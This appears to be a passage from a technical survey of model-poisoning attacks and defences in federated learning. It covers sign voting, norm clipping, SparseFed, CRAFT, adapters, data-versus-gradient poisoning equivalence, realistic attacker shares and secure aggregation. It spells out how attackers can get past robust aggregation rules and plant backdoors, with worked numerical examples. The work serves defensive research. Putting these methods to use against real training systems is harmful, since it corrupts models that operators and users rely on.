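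The version designed to resist attacks weights each client's vote by a running average of how often that client agreed with the majority, which the server updates after each round. In tests on unevenly divided CIFAR10 images, malicious clients inverted their model weights, sent random ones or trained on false labels. This version lost less than 7% of accuracy with up to 15 of 31 clients malicious, while Krum, the median and SignSGD all did worse.

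None of these attackers chose which weights to contest. Suppose 10 of 31 clients are malicious, and they vote honestly on most weights but oppose the correct value where only 70% of honest clients support it. The correct value then gets about 0.7 × 21 = 14.7 of the 31 votes and loses. Since the server scores clients by agreement with the outcome, it counts the attackers as right and lowers the scores of most honest clients. A large model has many such weights for the attackers to choose from. VEM exploits the same weakness in FRL.

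Binary weights also limit what the model can learn. Without an attack, FedVote reached 80.5% on evenly divided CIFAR10 images and 74.6% on unevenly divided ones. Allowing a third value, 0, raised these figures to 82.5% and 77.6%.

### A limit on the length of an update

Norm clipping limits the length of each update to $M$. If $f$ of $n$ equally weighted clients are malicious, their combined contribution to the average has length at most $fM/n$, regardless of the number of parameters.

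Choosing a very small $M$ does not solve the problem. Once $M$ is smaller than the norms of the honest updates, the limit shortens honest and malicious updates alike, which slows training without reducing the attackers' share of the influence. Malicious clients can also all send updates in the same direction, whereas honest updates partly cancel each other.

Small contributions can add up over many rounds. Suppose $M = 1$ and one client in six is malicious. Over 10,000 rounds, the attackers' contributions add up to a length of about 17 if they push in an unrelated direction each round, and about 1,667 if they always push in the same direction. The model moves less than this because honest clients counteract the attack, but the clipping rule does not distinguish between the two cases.

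Xie and colleagues' CIFAR10 results, described earlier, fit this calculation. Norm clipping kept accuracy 14 points higher than a plain average did against the attack of Fang and colleagues and 32 points higher against Min-Max, but it made no difference against PoisonedFL, which pushes in the same direction throughout training. Xie and colleagues also note that limiting how far the parameters move does not guarantee a limit on how many more errors the model makes.

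Aiming at a fixed target isn't enough to keep an attack's direction steady. MPAF, an earlier attack that also uses fake clients, always aims at the same random model, but in Xie and colleagues' digit test under trimmed mean, more than 35% of its signs still reversed from one round to the next.

Some servers also add random noise to the clipped average. Sun and colleagues found that clipping with a small amount of noise weakened backdoor attacks on handwritten character recognition without reducing overall accuracy much. A backdoor may depend on precise changes to many parameters, which noise can disturb. Noise is much less useful against an untargeted attack that keeps pushing the model in the same direction, and it becomes less useful as the model grows.

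In a model with a million parameters and a norm limit of $M = 1$, 10 malicious clients among 100 can contribute a combined push of length 0.1 per round. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each parameter, the noise has a total length of about 1, as long as the longest update the server accepts. But the noise along the attackers' chosen direction is typically only 0.001, a hundredth of their push, because almost all of its length lies in other directions. To match the push, the server would need noise with a total length of 100, which would overwhelm the honest updates. Over $T$ rounds, the push also grows in proportion to $T$, while the noise grows only with $\sqrt{T}$.

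### Changing only some of the parameters

Top-k sparsification keeps the $k$ entries of an update with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Its effect on poisoning depends on whether the client or the server chooses which entries to keep.

When clients choose which parameters to send, each one sends its $k$ largest values and their positions. Mozaffari and colleagues report that this method reached 82.1% accuracy on CIFAR10 without an attack, compared with 85.4% for plain averaging, and cut communication per client from 40.2 to 30.8 megabytes. It offered no protection against poisoning, because a malicious client can pick the $k$ parameters where it does the most harm and send any values for them, and the server averages the result.

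Mozaffari and colleagues add that existing robust rules are incompatible with this method. For example, if clients hold different data and pick different parameters, fewer than half may send a value for a given parameter, which makes the median zero. The server would then ignore most of what the honest clients learned.

In SparseFed, from Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, the server chooses the parameters after it has combined the updates.

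1. Each client trains as usual, clips its update to length $L$ and sends all of it.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the average to a stored remainder from earlier rounds.
3. It applies the $k$ largest values of this sum to the model.
4. It keeps the rest as the new remainder.

Panda and colleagues expect attackers to need to change different parameters than honest clients do, so the server will usually not update the parameters attackers need. This would block Neurotoxin at first, since that attack hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change.

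They support the method with a certified radius, an upper limit on how far apart the poisoned and clean models can be at the end of training. Without sparsification it is

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + dc)^{\Lambda}\,\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ limits the attackers' contribution per round, $\Lambda$ is the sum of all step sizes and $c$ measures how strongly the gradient for one parameter reacts to a change in the model. If the server applies only $k$ values per round, and $2k$ is less than $d$, the limit becomes

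$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma) ,$$

where $\gamma$ limits the sum of the absolute values that sparsification leaves out. In this analysis, then, a smaller number of changed parameters does limit the attack, because an early error spreads to fewer parameters in each later round.

The limits are too large to be of much use for real training. With 7 million parameters, $\Lambda = 10$ and $c = \tfrac14$ (the value of $c$ that Panda and colleagues derive for a single-layer network), the first limit is more than $10^{63}$ times $\rho$. Applying 50,000 values per round reduces the factor to about $10^{45}$. The formula measures $\rho$ by the sum of absolute values, whereas clipping limits the Euclidean length. An update of length $L$ can have a sum of absolute values as large as $L\sqrt{d}$, which brings back a factor of about 2,600 for this model.

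The first formula, as stated, can also fail when step sizes are below 1. With ten steps of size 0.1 and $dc = 100$, it gives a limit of $101\rho$. But the definition of $c$ allows an error to grow elevenfold in each step and reach about $2.6 \times 10^8\,\rho$. The case for SparseFed therefore depends mostly on experiments.

The SparseFed experiments were unusually large. In the main test on photographs, 100,000 simulated devices each held images from a single class, 2% of devices were malicious, and 100 devices took part in each round. In a test on handwritten characters, 35,000 devices each took part exactly once and trained a network with 40 million parameters. The attackers mostly tried to change the model's predictions on chosen inputs. Panda and colleagues report that SparseFed lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1% and reduced the attack's success on the handwritten characters by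 over 97%.

Two features of the algorithm still leave it open to attack. First, selecting the largest values favours attackers who concentrate their updates on a few parameters. If two of 100 clients each put an entire update of length $L$ into one parameter, they change its average by $0.02L$. An honest update of length $L$ spread evenly over 7 million parameters changes each parameter by about $0.0004L$. The two attackers could therefore match the honest clients on about 2,800 parameters at once, even if all honest clients agreed. Real honest updates are less even, so the true number would be lower.

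Second, the server accumulates the values it leaves out, so it delays a steady push by attackers but does not remove it. Suppose the server applies a value only once it reaches 1, and attackers add 0.01 per round to a parameter that honest clients hardly change. After 100 rounds, the accumulated value reaches 1 and the server applies all of it. Honest contributions that vary by chance tend to cancel out over those rounds.

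### Using compression to find attackers

Compression can also be used to test each update. Shome and Eiers (2026) propose CRAFT in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*. The server compresses every update it receives and records five quantities, including the relative error and change in direction caused by compression, and the compressed size. It then gives less weight to clients whose results are far from the majority's and takes a weighted median of the original updates.

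Shome and Eiers found that top-k compression separates honest from malicious updates less well than compressors that store every value to within a set error. Their explanation is that top-k mainly reveals one quantity, the share of the update's squared length contributed by the retained values.

In tests on three datasets against six attacks, with nine of 25 clients malicious, CRAFT was the most accurate method in 7 of 18 cases and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. All clients drew data from the same distribution, which makes honest updates easier to recognise. Shome and Eiers argue that an attack strong enough to matter is likely to alter the compression results. That argument is weaker for an attack that repeats small changes, since it need not be strong in any single round.

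### Training a small part of the model, or one direction at a time

Two other methods reduce the number of values much more sharply. One is fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. The server freezes a weight matrix $W$ of a trained model, and clients train two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of rank 8 have 65,536 parameters, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

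This reduction gives no protection under a plain average. Blanchard and colleagues' argument about weighted sums applies to 65,536 numbers as well as to 16.8 million, so one client can still set the average adapter to any value. Even a rank-1 adapter can dominate the layer's output if its values are large enough.

Under a distance test, the effect depends on how much honest clients' updates differ. If each parameter varies as much between clients as before, the permitted shift shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{256} = 16$. But everything the clients learn must now fit in the adapter, so its values may differ more between clients than those of the full matrix did.

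An experiment that only tests reversing both factors of an adapter could make adapters look much safer than they are, because the two sign changes cancel in the product. Suppose each factor is a single number and four honest clients send 1 for both. If a fifth client sends −9 for both, each average becomes −1 and the product is still 1. If it sends −9 for one factor and 1 for the other, the product becomes −1.

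Zeroth-order training goes further and can reduce a client's update to a single number.

1. The server sends a random seed, from which every client generates the same random direction $z$ with one entry per model parameter.
2. Each client moves the model slightly forwards and backwards along $z$ and measures the error on its own data in both positions.
3. It sends the server the difference divided by the distance between the two positions.
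4. The server averages these numbers and moves the model along $z$ in the direction that lowers the error.

The client's update has dimension 1 however large the model is, and an attacker cannot choose $z$. But if the server takes a plain average, the example with five clients from the beginning still applies. A malicious client can send an extreme number and move the model as far along $z$ as the attacker wants. PoisonedFL ruins models by moving them far in a random direction, so a single number should be enough to ruin the model here too.

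If the server caps the number at $C$, attackers can do little harm in one round, but they can still push the model steadily along a fixed direction $v$ of length 1. In each round they send $+C$ or $-C$, whichever moves the model towards $v$. If a share $\alpha$ of clients does this and the entries of $z$ follow a standard normal distribution, they move the model along $v$ by about $0.8\,\alpha C$ times the server's step size per round. In a large model most of the movement goes in other directions, which slows both the attackers and honest training, so the attackers' share of the influence need not shrink.

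The clean test of dimension proposed earlier could also use adapters of several ranks, or different numbers of random directions, as long as the cap on each client stays the same and the attack is designed for the format.

### The measured results side by side

Only the SignSGD and client-chosen top-k experiments used the same data, split the same way among clients, and the same training procedure. Other comparisons between rows are unreliable because the attacks, networks and numbers of clients differed. FedVote's accuracy without an attack comes from a separate part of the paper and may have been measured in a different setting from its attack test. SparseFed's results concern attacks on chosen inputs, while the rest concern overall accuracy.

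| Restriction | What a client sends | Cap on one client | Accuracy without attack | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignSGD (Mozaffari and colleagues, CIFAR10) | One sign per parameter | One vote per parameter | 79.1% | 39.7% with 10% malicious, 10.0% with 20% |
| Client-chosen top-k (Mozaffari and colleagues, CIFAR10) | The $k$ largest values and their positions | None | 82.1% | As vulnerable as plain averaging, which fell to 10.0% with 10% malicious |
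| FedVote with reputation (Yue and colleagues, CIFAR10) | −1 or +1 for each weight | One vote per weight, adjusted for past agreement | 74.6% | Less than 7% lower with up to 15 of 31 malicious |
| Norm clipping (Xie and colleagues, CIFAR10) | Any numbers | Total length $M$ | 65.0% | 37.1% under Min-Max, 10.0% under PoisonedFL |
| SparseFed (Panda and colleagues, handwritten characters) | Any numbers, of which the server applies $k$ after averaging | Total length $L$ | At most 1% lower than without the defence | Attack success reduced by over 97% |

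## What attackers can reach in deployed systems

In most experiments so far, malicious clients write their own updates, take part in nearly every round and make up a tenth or more of all clients. Someone attacking a deployed system may have none of these advantages. The updates an attacker can send depend on its access, and it can send them less often if it controls a smaller share of the clients.

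### Changing the data but not the program

To choose an update directly, an attacker has to control the program that computes it. On a phone, that means getting past the operating system's protections or imitating the program well enough that the server accepts the update. Changing the training data is much easier, because a phone's owner can type misleading sentences into a keyboard app, and the unmodified program will train on them and send the resulting update.

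An attacker who controls only the training data can reach only updates that training produces. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this restriction with the function $\max(x, y)$, which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no data can produce a gradient of 7, but an attacker who writes the update directly can send 7.

The number of values a client can choose gives a rough idea of how much smaller the reachable set is than the full space of updates. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a client with 50 images can choose 153,600 values. If the network has 11.2 million parameters, the client's possible updates form a surface of at most 153,600 dimensions, or 1.4% of the total. The client would need about 3,650 images to choose as many values as the network has parameters. An attack can still succeed with fewer images if some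 of the reachable updates are harmful enough.

### When data can do as much as an update

For one family of methods, the reachable set is large enough. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a model $\theta_n$ of its own in addition to the shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

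$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n R(\rho, \theta_n),$$

where $L_n$ is the error of the user's model on its data $D_n$, and $R$ penalises the distance between the two models, for example $\lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|_2^2$. Each user sends the server the gradient of its penalty with respect to $\rho$.

According to the theorem, for any target model, an attacker who writes its own gradients can bring the shared model to the target, with those gradients settling at a fixed value, if and only if it can bring the shared model as close to the target as it likes by choosing a dataset and then training honestly. The proof relies on four assumptions.

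- The error $L_n$ of every user is convex, which rules out separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The server's step size is constant.
- The penalty is the squared distance, the plain distance or a smoothed version of it.
- A user who supplies enough honest data ends up with a personal model as close as desired to the one it prefers, whatever the other users send. The paper calls this local PAC* learning and proves it for linear and logistic regression.

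A one-parameter model illustrates the conversion. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, nine honest users have so much data that their own models stay at 1, and the attacker wants $\rho = -1$.

1. At $\rho = -1$, each honest user sends a gradient of $2(-1 - 1) = -4$, which makes −36 in total. An attacker who writes its own gradient sends 36 to cancel this.
2. A user whose own model is −19 would honestly send the same gradient, since $2(-1 + 19) = 36$.
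3. The attacker therefore makes up many data points that follow $y = -19x$ and lets the program train on them. With enough points, its model ends up close to −19.

This is the attack on the plain average again, but without any access to the program.

But the conversion can require a lot of data. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues construct a single poisoned point whose features grow in proportion to the number of users $N$ and whose label grows with $N^2$. Such a point would be easy to spot. An attacker who keeps the features at an ordinary size needs on the order of $N^2$ points, or about a trillion for a million users. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient attacks that never converge.

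Deep networks generally don't satisfy the fourth assumption. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so a user has no single preferred model. The result then applies only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, and only if the attacker can produce inputs with any internal representation it chooses.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, one attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each and tried to make the model read every digit as the next one up. It succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images that had pixel values outside the valid range, but needed far more when the pixels were valid. When the penalty was the plain distance instead of the squared distance, even an attacker that chose its gradients directly failed. The gradient of the plain distance is never longer than $\lambda$, which limits each user's influence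 on the shared model.

Because of the equivalence, the limits on robust aggregation also apply to data poisoning. In the earlier example with eight clients at 0 and two at 1, the two at 1 could be running the unmodified program on false data, and the server could not tell them from honest clients with unusual data.

### Poisoned images for neural networks

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested the conversion on neural networks trained on CIFAR10, with an attacker who acts at each training step.

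1. It computes a harmful gradient from the current model and its own sample of data. It may reverse the average gradient, for instance, or use the shift from *A Little Is Enough*.
2. It searches for images and labels whose gradient is as similar as possible to the harmful one. This is gradient inversion again, but with an approximate search in place of the formula for linear regression.
3. It adds the images to the training batch, and starts again with the updated model.

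There may be no image whose gradient exactly matches the harmful one, because the harmful gradient did not come from a real image. Even so, Bouaziz and colleagues report that they reduced networks to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data, and that attacks also succeeded against a robust aggregation rule. Poisoned data did less damage overall than freely chosen gradients, but the worst outcome was the same.

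This attacker sees the current model before every step and makes new images each time. On a phone, someone with that much access could usually write the update directly, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary data poisoner can do. The result matters more for a server that requires proof of honest training. As Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, a data poisoner can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did the computation correctly. Such a proof would limit clients to updates that data can produce, and some of those can still ruin a model.

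*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) restricts the attacker further. The attacker can change only a fixed share of the labels in each batch, and none of the inputs. Finding the best labels for all of training is a combinatorial problem that depends on every later step, so in each round the attacker picks the labels whose gradient is least aligned with the honest one. The analysis covers softmax regression (a linear classifier) but not deep networks.

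*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the best guarantees against arbitrary updates cannot be improved even if attackers can only poison data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds a difference between the two attacks in how well the trained model handles new data. The attackers' effect on this performance scales with $\sqrt{\kappa}$ for arbitrary updates and with $f/(n-f)$ for poisoned data, where $\kappa$ measures how far the aggregation rule can deviate from the honest average relative to the spread of honest updates. With 1% of clients malicious, the lower limit derived earlier makes $\sqrt{\kappa}$ at least 0.05, while $f/(n-f)$ is about 0.01.

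Being able to send any update therefore makes an attack easier and often stronger, but poisoning can work without this freedom. Mozaffari and colleagues' explanation applies most directly to attackers who control the client program, which is the hardest kind of access to gain.

### How often an attacker takes part

If a share $\alpha$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random, a round contains at least one malicious client with probability $1 - (1 - \alpha)^n$. For $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and $n = 100$, this probability is 9.5%. Two or more appear in about 0.5% of rounds, and five or more in roughly one round in 15 million. In many laboratory tests, an average of five of the 25 clients in each round are malicious.

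| Malicious share | Clients per round | Rounds with any attacker | Attackers' average share of those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of a large population | 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1% of a large population | 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% of a large population | 5,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 client in 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 clients in 100 | 10 | 67% | 15% |
| 20% of a large population | 25 | 99.6% | 20% |

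The third column matters most under a plain average, because one malicious client can set the result, while the fourth matters more under a robust rule. When 1% of clients are malicious, they can hardly ever supply the close neighbours that the attacks on Krum rely on.

The second and fourth rows show that small simulations can exaggerate the weight of a malicious update. One malicious client among 100 takes part about as often as an attacker with 0.1% of a huge population, but it makes up a tenth of the round instead of a hundredth, so its update has ten times the weight in the average.

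### Attacks at realistic scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, tested attacks with such small shares. They defined eight threat models by what the attacker can change, whether it sees the model and whether it can adapt during training, and judged two of them realistic. In the first, the attacker poisons its data once before training and never sees the model. They estimate that this attacker could control up to 0.1% of clients. In the second, the attacker breaks into devices, reads each model they receive and writes their updates, but controls at most 0.01% of clients.

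These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. The main argument for them is cost. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 per device. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app. Someone who controlled that many phones could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware.

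The model poisoners in these tests trained to increase the error on their own data, then rescaled the resulting update to do as much damage as the server's rule allowed. The data poisoners swapped labels. The table shows accuracy under a plain average, taken from the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
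| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A later part of the paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. But they also argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a real service. By that standard, losses of 9 or 10 points are serious.

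Their accuracy measure also favours the plain average. They record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, but the model poisoners multiply their updates by as much as $10^{20}$, which ends all useful learning once the server selects one of them. On FEMNIST, the server makes 25,000 selections over 500 rounds, so if 0.01% of clients are malicious, it selects a malicious client 2.5 times on average and has about an 8% chance of never selecting one. In most runs, then, the reported accuracy must come from a model that existed before the first attack. An operator who tests every version and can go back to an earlier one would keep that model, but an operator who releases the last version would not.

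The results for robust aggregation rules are more convincing. Within the realistic ranges, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, where 0.1% of clients were model poisoners, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or trimmed mean and fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping.

PoisonedFL, which accumulates small pushes in one direction, appeared only later. If the norm limit is 1 and 0.1% of clients are malicious, its pushes could add up to a length of at most about 10 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,667 if one client in six is malicious. Xie and colleagues' results therefore do not carry over directly to a system where attackers are this rare.

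Data poisoners can vary the amount of mislabelled data as a crude substitute for a step size. More mislabelled data produces a longer update and a larger error. Against the plain average, each malicious client used 20,000 to 50,000 examples, while honest clients had about 20 to 50. Multi-Krum discarded most updates from datasets even slightly larger than an honest client's, and mostly accepted those from about ten examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data a client may use. If the client program enforces the limit, an attacker who controls only the data cannot bypass it.

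For training among organisations, they simulated dishonest customers who feed false data to 50 institutions. The false data had no effect, even with plain averaging of the updates. They did not test an institution that writes its own malicious updates, because contracts and professionally maintained software make this unlikely. If it happened, Blanchard and colleagues' argument would apply in full.

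### Objections to the low estimates

Farhadkhani and colleagues reject the conclusion that gradient attacks are unrealistic, because their theorem shows how to carry out such attacks with ordinary data. They also argue that fake accounts are easy to create, citing Facebook's removal of around 6 billion in 2019. Their experiment doesn't settle whether these attacks are realistic, though, because its single attacker was one of only 11 users. Bouaziz and colleagues similarly dispute that data poisoning does limited harm, but the lowest share they test, 1%, is ten times the 0.1% estimate, and their attacker acts at every step.

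The dispute depends largely on whether the operator can keep out fake clients. PoisonedFL assumes that it cannot, while Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it can and say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. If one computer can pass for thousands of phones, neither the cost argument nor the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% hold.

### Backdoors under less ideal conditions

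Chen and colleagues also argue that laboratory studies overstate the risk. They built TFLlib, a test system for images, text and tables, and compared an "ideal" setting with a "practical" one. In both, the server selects ten of 100 clients per round and takes a plain average of their updates, without any defence. Malicious clients make up 1% to 10% of the total and cannot see honest updates.

In the practical setting, clients hold different mixtures of data, slower devices train for fewer passes, and some updates never arrive. The ideal setting removes these differences, except that FEMNIST is still divided by writer. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 and FEMNIST for 2,000 rounds. They also trained a small language model on news articles and film reviews, and a simple network on shopping and hospital records, for 500 rounds each. They measured the average success rate of a backdoor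 over the last tenth of the rounds, and how much that rate fluctuated.

In the ideal setting, several backdoor attacks worked almost every time on many datasets. The practical setting produced a more mixed picture.

- On the hospital records, an attack that targets rare inputs remained effective, while Neurotoxin, model replacement and an attack that splits its trigger among several clients did much worse.
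- On the shopping records, the split-trigger attack worked well at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would probably notice.
- On CIFAR10, the news articles and the film reviews, several attacks still had high success rates.
- More malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful, and some attacks with high average success fluctuated widely from round to round.

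Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to attackers taking part less often. But the two settings, as they define them, differ only in data, devices and connections, so comparing them cannot show that participation has an effect. Chen and colleagues also rule out scaled-up updates, which are the core of model replacement, and do not specify the scaling factors in their tests. The poor results for model replacement may therefore reflect a weakened version of the attack.

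The estimate that an attack has a 0.001% chance of lasting five consecutive rounds understates the attacker's chances. It is correct for one particular client when the server selects a tenth of all clients each round. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the probability that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

Both research teams agree that random selection and small shares of attackers weaken poisoning, and that researchers should test the simple rules that operators use. They differ on what counts as a small share. The lowest share in Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests is ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning and 100 times their limit for model poisoning. The findings also cover different attacks, because Chen and colleagues left their incomplete results on untargeted attacks out of their paper. Backdoors can therefore remain a real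 threat while untargeted attacks do little harm. The 2026 study is not an independent check of the earlier results, and it provides little evidence on whether attackers succeed by searching a large space for the most damaging update.

### What the server cannot check under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. To do this, each pair of clients commonly agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to send 1, 2 and −50. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share −7, and the second and third share 13.

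1. The first client sends $1 + 40 - 7 = 34$.
2. The second sends $2 - 40 + 13 = -25$.
3. The third sends $-50 + 7 - 13 = -56$.

The server adds up the masked values and gets −47, which is the true sum because the secret numbers cancel. This sum doesn't reveal that one client sent −50. Real systems do this for every parameter, using numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit so that each masked value looks completely random.

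The server therefore cannot compare a client's update with other clients' updates or with the client's earlier ones, or measure its length. The client program can clip the update before masking it, which limits an attacker who can only poison the training data, but an attacker who controls the program can skip the clipping.

Secure aggregation also makes restrictions on the update space hard to enforce. SignSGD needs only the sum of the clients' signs, and FRL only the sum of their rankings, so secure aggregation could supply both. But the server could not check whether a hidden update consisted of signs or formed a valid ranking. A malicious client could send −54 instead of −1 and regain the influence that the restriction was meant to remove. To prevent this, clients would have to prove cryptographically that their hidden updates are valid.

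As a compromise, the server could divide 100 clients into ten groups, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the ten sums. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, at most one group contains an attacker in more than 99% of rounds, and the median works well. If 20% are malicious, only about one group in ten has no attackers. Whether this defence is adequate depends on the same disputed estimates of the share of malicious clients.

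Half of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey list secure aggregation, including four of the nine from industry. IBM's platform and Flower, a widely available framework, list both secure aggregation and Krum, although the two methods cannot simply be run together. A feature list also doesn't show which features an operator has switched on.

### The evidence from real deployments

Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe a real poisoning of a deployed federated system. Their conclusions rest on simulations, estimated costs and features of published platforms. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot obtain the datasets behind real deployments, and state that applications in production use only plain averaging. Because the group includes Google researchers, the statement about averaging is some evidence of what operators do, but it does not describe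 any particular company's defences against fake devices or abnormal updates.

The absence of incidents from these studies is weak evidence that attacks are rare. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85% without an attack, and a successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. Even if an attack ruined the model, the public might not find out, because phones use an already released model while the new one is in training, and the operator could discard the damaged version before any user saw it. Secure aggregation would also make an attack harder to investigate later, since the server would have no record of what each client sent.
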